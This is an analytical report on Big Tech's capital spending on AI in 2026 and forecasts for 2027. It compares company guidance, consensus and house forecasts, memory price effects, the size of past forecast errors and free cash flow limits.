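Even an accurate dollar figure for AI spending wouldn't measure how much computing power the money bought, because spending can also rise when prices do. Microsoft's original plan for 2026 implied 61% growth in capital spending, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft beats expectations but its guidance comes up light, disappointing investors* (2026). Without the $25 billion that Microsoft attributed to higher component prices, growth would have been 40%.

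Amazon's disclosure is narrower, covering only the $20 billion increase from its February plan of $200 billion. *Amazon lifts 2026 capex to US$220 billion* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company attributed that increase entirely to memory prices. The February plan may already have allowed for some higher prices.

SemiAnalysis estimates a much larger effect. Its April 2026 post, quoted by Tom's Hardware, put memory at about 8% of hyperscaler spending in 2023 and 2024 and forecast 30% for 2026. Price data make this plausible. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) reports that contract prices for server memory rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and forecasts a further rise of about 270% in 2026. If prices rise steadily through 2026, they will average nearly four times their mid-2025 level. About $8 of every $100 of capex in 2024 went to memory. At the 2026 average price, the same memory would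 cost about $31 and, with other spending unchanged, make up 25% of the total. A modest shift toward equipment with more memory would then raise the share to 30%. However, this calculation probably overstates memory's share because it applies server memory prices to the high-bandwidth memory inside AI chips, which is priced under separate contracts.

Other estimates of memory's share of spending differ. Deloitte's *Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected* also gives roughly 30% of data center investment for 2026, but doesn't credit the figure to its own analysis, so it may not be independent. TrendForce says 47% in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 47% would be about $417 billion of the $886.7 billion that TrendForce forecast in August for nine cloud companies. TrendForce (2026) had forecast only $618.7 billion for the entire world market in DRAM, the main type of working memory. Cloud companies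 also buy flash storage, so 47% is possible, but SemiAnalysis's 30% is easier to believe because 47% would require the nine to buy a very large part of the world's memory.

If memory made up 30% of capital spending, it would cost the four companies about $219 billion in 2026. The same memory would cost about $57 billion at mid-2025 prices, so higher prices would add as much as $162 billion. Microsoft and Amazon together disclosed only $45 billion of such added cost. Subtracting $45 billion from the $730 billion midpoint of guidance lowers 2026 growth in combined capital spending from about 75% to 65%, and subtracting $162 billion lowers it to about 37%.

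## How forecasts are made and how far they have missed

Forecasts of combined capex come in four kinds. Summed guidance adds up what the companies say they will spend. The consensus averages bank and brokerage analysts' forecasts for each company, which data firms such as FactSet and Visible Alpha collect. A house forecast comes from a single bank or research firm. Trend extrapolation fits a growth rate to past spending and extends it forward.

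A bank may quote a consensus forecast that differs from its own. In early 2026, Goldman Sachs analysts quoted a consensus of $667 billion for the year, according to Finviz's *AI Overdrive*, while Langer (2026), in *Goldman Sachs*, gives the bank's own projection as $737 billion. The two are easy to confuse when articles attribute either number only to "Goldman".

### Company guidance for 2026

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta gave guidance for 2026 with their year-end results. Microsoft gave none for the calendar year until April, so the January column uses Platformonomics' estimate of at least $140 billion. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and totals are sums of the rows.

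| Company | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 (estimate) | 190 | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 630–660 | 695–725 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The July post on Platformonomics gave a total of $735–750 billion, which doesn't match the rows in its table. Microsoft's change in lease accounting also made the increase since April look smaller. Without that change, the July total would have been $735–760 billion, up $35–40 billion from April instead of $20–25 billion.

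Headlines differ partly because writers pick different points in these ranges. The Financial Times' *Big Tech's $725bn AI spending spree* used the top of the April range, whose midpoint was $710 billion. In February, Axios had reported $610 billion, based on midpoints. The midpoints for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta add up to $505 billion, which leaves $105 billion for Microsoft. That matches the Bloomberg consensus that LPL Research's *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* (2026) gives for Microsoft's financial year ending in June 2026, so Axios probably mixed one company's financial year with three calendar years. Planned spending rose by $65 billion if both totals use midpoints and the January total includes $140 billion for Microsoft, but the two headline figures, three months apart, differ by $115 billion.

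A company can spend more or less than its guidance. Microsoft spent $34.9 billion in July to September 2025, more than the roughly $30 billion its officials had predicted, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026) reports that a year later Microsoft forecast more than $50 billion for the same quarter and spent $45.2 billion. Analysts had also expected more, according to *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). Late deliveries caused the shortfall and also led Microsoft to cut its forecast for the year to $170 billion. The cut was about as large as the shortfall, so Microsoft evidently didn't expect to catch up by December. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* reports that Microsoft expects spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027 as the delayed capacity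 arrives.

### How the consensus for 2026 rose

The consensus for 2026 has risen about two and a half times since the start of 2025.

| Date | Consensus for 2026, $ billion | Companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about 314 | "Major hyperscalers", including Alphabet and Meta | Barton (implied) |
| October 2025, before third-quarter results | 465 | Probably the four plus Oracle | Goldman Sachs |
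| Autumn 2025, after Alphabet and Meta reported | 518 | "Major hyperscalers", including Alphabet and Meta | Barton |
| December 2025 | 527 | Probably the four plus Oracle | Goldman Sachs |
| January 2026, before fourth-quarter results | about 540 | Probably the four plus Oracle | Finviz (implied) |
| By March 2026 | 667 | Probably the four plus Oracle | Finviz, Longport |
| May 2026 | 755 | The four plus Oracle | Miami Herald |
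| August 2026 | 794 | "US hyperscalers" | Goldman Sachs |

Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, published by the investment firm Coatue, gives the earliest figure, a consensus of $518 billion, which was 65% higher than at the start of that year. The October and December figures come from Goldman Sachs. Longport's *$667 billion frenzy! Giant AI spending approaches its peak* attributes the $667 billion to FactSet. The Miami Herald names the five companies behind the $755 billion and gives growth of 83%, which implies 2025 spending of about $413 billion. The $667 billion figure came with growth of 62%, which implies almost the same 2025 spending, so it very probably covers the same five companies. The August figure comes from Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026).

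### The size of the errors

The percentage error of a forecast is the forecast minus the actual figure, divided by the actual figure. A negative result means the forecast was too low. Goldman Sachs found that the consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied capital spending growth of roughly 20%, but actual growth exceeded 50% in both years.

Applying 20% growth to the four companies' 2024 spending of $251 billion gives a forecast of about $301 billion for 2025. They spent $416 billion, so the error was (301 − 416) / 416, or −28%. Applying 20% growth to 2023 spending gives a forecast of $186 billion for 2024, when they spent $251 billion, an error of −26%. Some articles divide the difference by the forecast rather than by actual spending, which puts 2025 spending 38% above the forecast.

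The errors don't seem to be shrinking. If spending in 2026 matches the August consensus of $794 billion, the January figure of about $540 billion will have been 32% too low.

### Why analysts forecast too little

One explanation is that analysts wait for companies to announce their plans. The timing of the revisions supports this. The consensus rose by only about $13 billion between mid-December 2025 and the start of the next round of results, then by $127 billion as the companies reported. Amazon's guidance was $200 billion, compared with a consensus of about $147 billion, according to Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026*. That difference of about $53 billion could alone account for two-fifths of the $127 billion increase.

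Analysts' waiting for guidance explains why their revisions come in jumps, but not why they started so low. Their larger mistake came before the companies had given any guidance. The guidance was also too low, though by much less. For the three companies that gave figures in January, the combined midpoint rose 11% by October, from $505 billion to $560 billion, and Amazon attributed $20 billion of the increase to memory prices.

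In December 2025 analysts expected growth in capital spending to slow from 75% in the third quarter of 2025 to 49% in the fourth and 25% by the end of 2026. The four companies instead spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

An annual growth rate can hide how sharp a slowdown analysts are assuming. Platformonomics' totals and growth rates imply that the four companies spent about $127 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Repeating that amount in every quarter of 2026 would have produced $508 billion, 22% more than in 2025. The December consensus implied growth of about 28%, so analysts were in effect forecasting that quarterly spending would almost stop rising.

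Estimates for single companies moved even further. iTiger's *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* reports that the forecast for Alphabet's 2027 capital spending rose from $82 billion to $301 billion.

Adding a fixed percentage to the consensus forecast would have worked in 2024 and 2025, but it would fail in a year when spending fell. Hyperscaler capex fell from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, according to the fund manager Vanguard.

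### House forecasts above and below the consensus

In *Why Hyperscaler Capex Could Drop in 2026*, published in April 2025, the research firm Futuriom predicted another fall, with combined capex at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese company Alibaba dropping 20–30% the following year (Jander, 2025). Their capex was on course to exceed 22% of revenue in 2025, compared with 11–16% over the previous four years, and Jander expected the ratio to move back toward that range. If revenue stayed flat, a fall from 22% to 16% would cut capex by 27%, which is also the largest cut Jander thought a return to the historical average could cause.

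A fall of 20–30% from the four companies' 2025 total would have left $291–333 billion in 2026, less than half of current guidance. The arithmetic was sound, but the ratio did not have to return to its earlier average, which dated from before the companies were building for AI on this scale.

CreditSights came closer, but only after the companies had announced their plans. Its November 2025 forecast of $602 billion for the four and Oracle was 24% below the August consensus. By February, *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2026) had raised the forecast to about $750 billion, 6% below the August consensus. The market consensus in March was still $667 billion, 16% below the August figure.

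Some forecasts by investment firms start from chip sales instead of company budgets. In *Tracking Trillions*, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) took Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's data center revenue and assumed that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on AI computing. They then added the cost of the buildings and power plants that the chips would need. In their model, each chip and its share of the server cost $80,500 and draw 3 kilowatts, or 3.6 with cooling and other overhead. The data center costs $15 million per megawatt and new power costs $2,500 per kilowatt. Per chip, that is $54,000 for the building and $9,000 for electricity supply, if the building cost applies to the full 3.6 kilowatts. The model also assumes that some chips go into existing buildings.

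The model's total is $765 billion for 2026, rising to $1.6 trillion in 2031. It covers AI investment by all buyers, so it is close to the consensus for five companies only by coincidence. It is meant as a scenario for testing assumptions. The model also relies on Wall Street forecasts of Nvidia's sales, so if those are too low, its estimates for buildings and power will be too low as well.

### Epoch AI's growth trend

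Epoch AI makes no assumption about when growth will slow. It fits an exponential curve to the combined quarterly capex of the four companies and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025:

C(t) = C₀ × (1 + g)ᵗ

C(t) is quarterly capex after t years, C₀ is the fitted starting level and g is the annual growth rate. Epoch AI takes logarithms, which turns the curve into a straight line, and chooses the line with the smallest total squared gap from the data. A 10% gap in a small early quarter therefore counts as much as a 10% gap in a large recent one. The fitted growth rate is 72% a year, with a 90% interval of 66% to 78%. At 72%, spending grows about 14.5% each quarter and doubles in roughly 15 months.

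Epoch AI's projection that the four companies and Oracle would spend $770 billion in 2026 has been close so far. It assumed 70% growth, and the four companies' guidance implies 73–78%. FactSet's July sum of guidance for all five companies was close to $800 billion, about 4% more than Epoch AI projected, although it included some spending that Oracle planned for 2027.

The interval understates the real uncertainty because it assumes the trend will continue. It reflects only how precisely 11 quarters of data determine the growth rate. The starting date matters too, because 2023 was a low point. On Vanguard's figures, capex rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $416 billion in 2025, or about 34% a year. Extending that rate would have given only about $557 billion for 2026.

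### Free cash flow as a limit

Capex cannot indefinitely grow faster than the cash available to pay for it. Epoch AI fitted trends to the five companies' data and found that cash capex was growing 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%. At those rates, the ratio of capex to operating cash flow rises by about 38% a year, and a company spending 80% of its operating cash flow on capex would reach 100% in about eight months.

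For the five companies together, the two trends cross around the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI warned that a different starting date could move the crossing anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter, and that adjusting for seasonal patterns would delay it by about a quarter. The table compares Epoch AI's crossing date for each company with the company's free cash flow for July to September 2026, taken from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026).

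| Company | When the trends cross | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About mid-2026 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −9.1 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +18.6 |
| Four together | – | −26.1 |

The combined projection was right even without Oracle, which almost certainly deepened the deficit because its capex was 174% of its operating cash flow in the financial year that ended in May 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). According to the Financial Times, analysts' forecasts in May for the four companies' third-quarter free cash flow added up to a surplus of about $4 billion. That was $30 billion more than the actual result.

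Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative earlier than their own trends suggested, but a single quarter can be misleading. Alphabet's free cash flow was reduced by a $5.2 billion European Union fine and by the cost of building up stocks of its AI chips for sale to customers. It would still have been negative without the fine, and it had also been negative in the second quarter, for the first time since Alphabet's 2004 stock market listing, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon usually collects a lot of cash at the end of the year, so combined free cash flow could improve in the fourth quarter.

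A company with negative free cash flow can keep building by spending its savings, borrowing or selling shares. Goldman Sachs argued in December 2025 that supply bottlenecks or investors' appetite were more likely to limit capex than cash flow or balance sheets. Microsoft has since run into late deliveries. Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% in July after it raised its spending forecast and reported negative free cash flow. They fell 12.6% after its October results, though disappointing advertising revenue may also have contributed to that fall.

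王 reports that S&P Global Ratings expects negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 for the four companies, plus Oracle and SpaceX, with a recovery only by 2029. Microsoft is an exception for now and expects its cash flow to stay positive through June 2027.

### Forecasts for 2027 and the case for a slowdown

None of the four companies has given a figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Platformonomics considers a combined $1 trillion likely, which would require growth of 35–39% from current guidance.

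In June 2026, analysts expected the hyperscalers' capital spending to reach about $920 billion in 2027, with growth slowing from 84% to 22%. *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元* (龙, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs considered this too low and set a base case of $1.1 trillion. Goldman reasoned that AI investment might reach 2–3% of GDP, as investment in railways and the car industry once did. Its upper case of $1.4 trillion depended on how much cash the companies could generate and how much they could borrow in the bond market.

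By September the consensus had reached Goldman's June base case, and Goldman had raised its own forecast to $1.2 trillion, according to 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026). TrendForce expects more than $1.5 trillion for its wider group of nine companies. Telecompaper reports that TrendForce raised its 2027 growth forecast from 50% to 60%. Higher equipment costs partly explain the increase, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026), so some of the added spending won't buy more computing power.

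| Forecast for 2027 | Date | Companies | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | June 2026 | Hyperscalers | 920 |
| Goldman Sachs base case | June 2026 | Hyperscalers | 1,100 |
| Goldman Sachs upper case | June 2026 | Hyperscalers | 1,400 |
| Consensus | September 2026 | Five US companies | 1,100 |
| Goldman Sachs | September 2026 | Five US companies | 1,200 |
| Platformonomics | October 2026 | The four | 1,000 |
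| TrendForce | October 2026 | Nine | More than 1,500 |
| Epoch AI's 70% trend, extended one more year | – | The four plus Oracle | about 1,300 |

Analysts again expect growth to stop after 2027. Vanguard shows a consensus of about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion in each of the next three years. Given the record of past forecasts, this is weak evidence of a plateau. But 70% growth can't continue for long either, since it would take the five companies' spending to about $2.2 trillion in 2028.

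S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to expect spending to slow eventually. In past investment cycles, companies kept building until the return on the next project no longer covered the cost of financing it, and then cut back. Goldman Sachs estimated in September that the five companies would need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even on their planned spending. Lee and Greenbaum describe how delays could bring the slowdown sooner: if enough projects stall, investors could doubt that revenue will arrive in time, leading companies to postpone or shrink their plans.

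Recent evidence points the other way, at least for the near term. In the third quarter of 2026, cloud revenue grew 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google. In August, Goldman Sachs checked indicators that tend to move before AI capital spending does and found all of them near the top of their range since 2022. They included imports of chip-making equipment in Taiwan and South Korea and rental prices for AI chips.

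A slowdown would take time to show up in annual totals. Guidance implies that the four companies will spend $205–225 billion in the last quarter of 2026. If they held spending at that level, their 2027 total would still be 14–22% higher than in 2026. Quarterly spending in 2027 would have to average 12–18% below that level for the annual total to stay flat.
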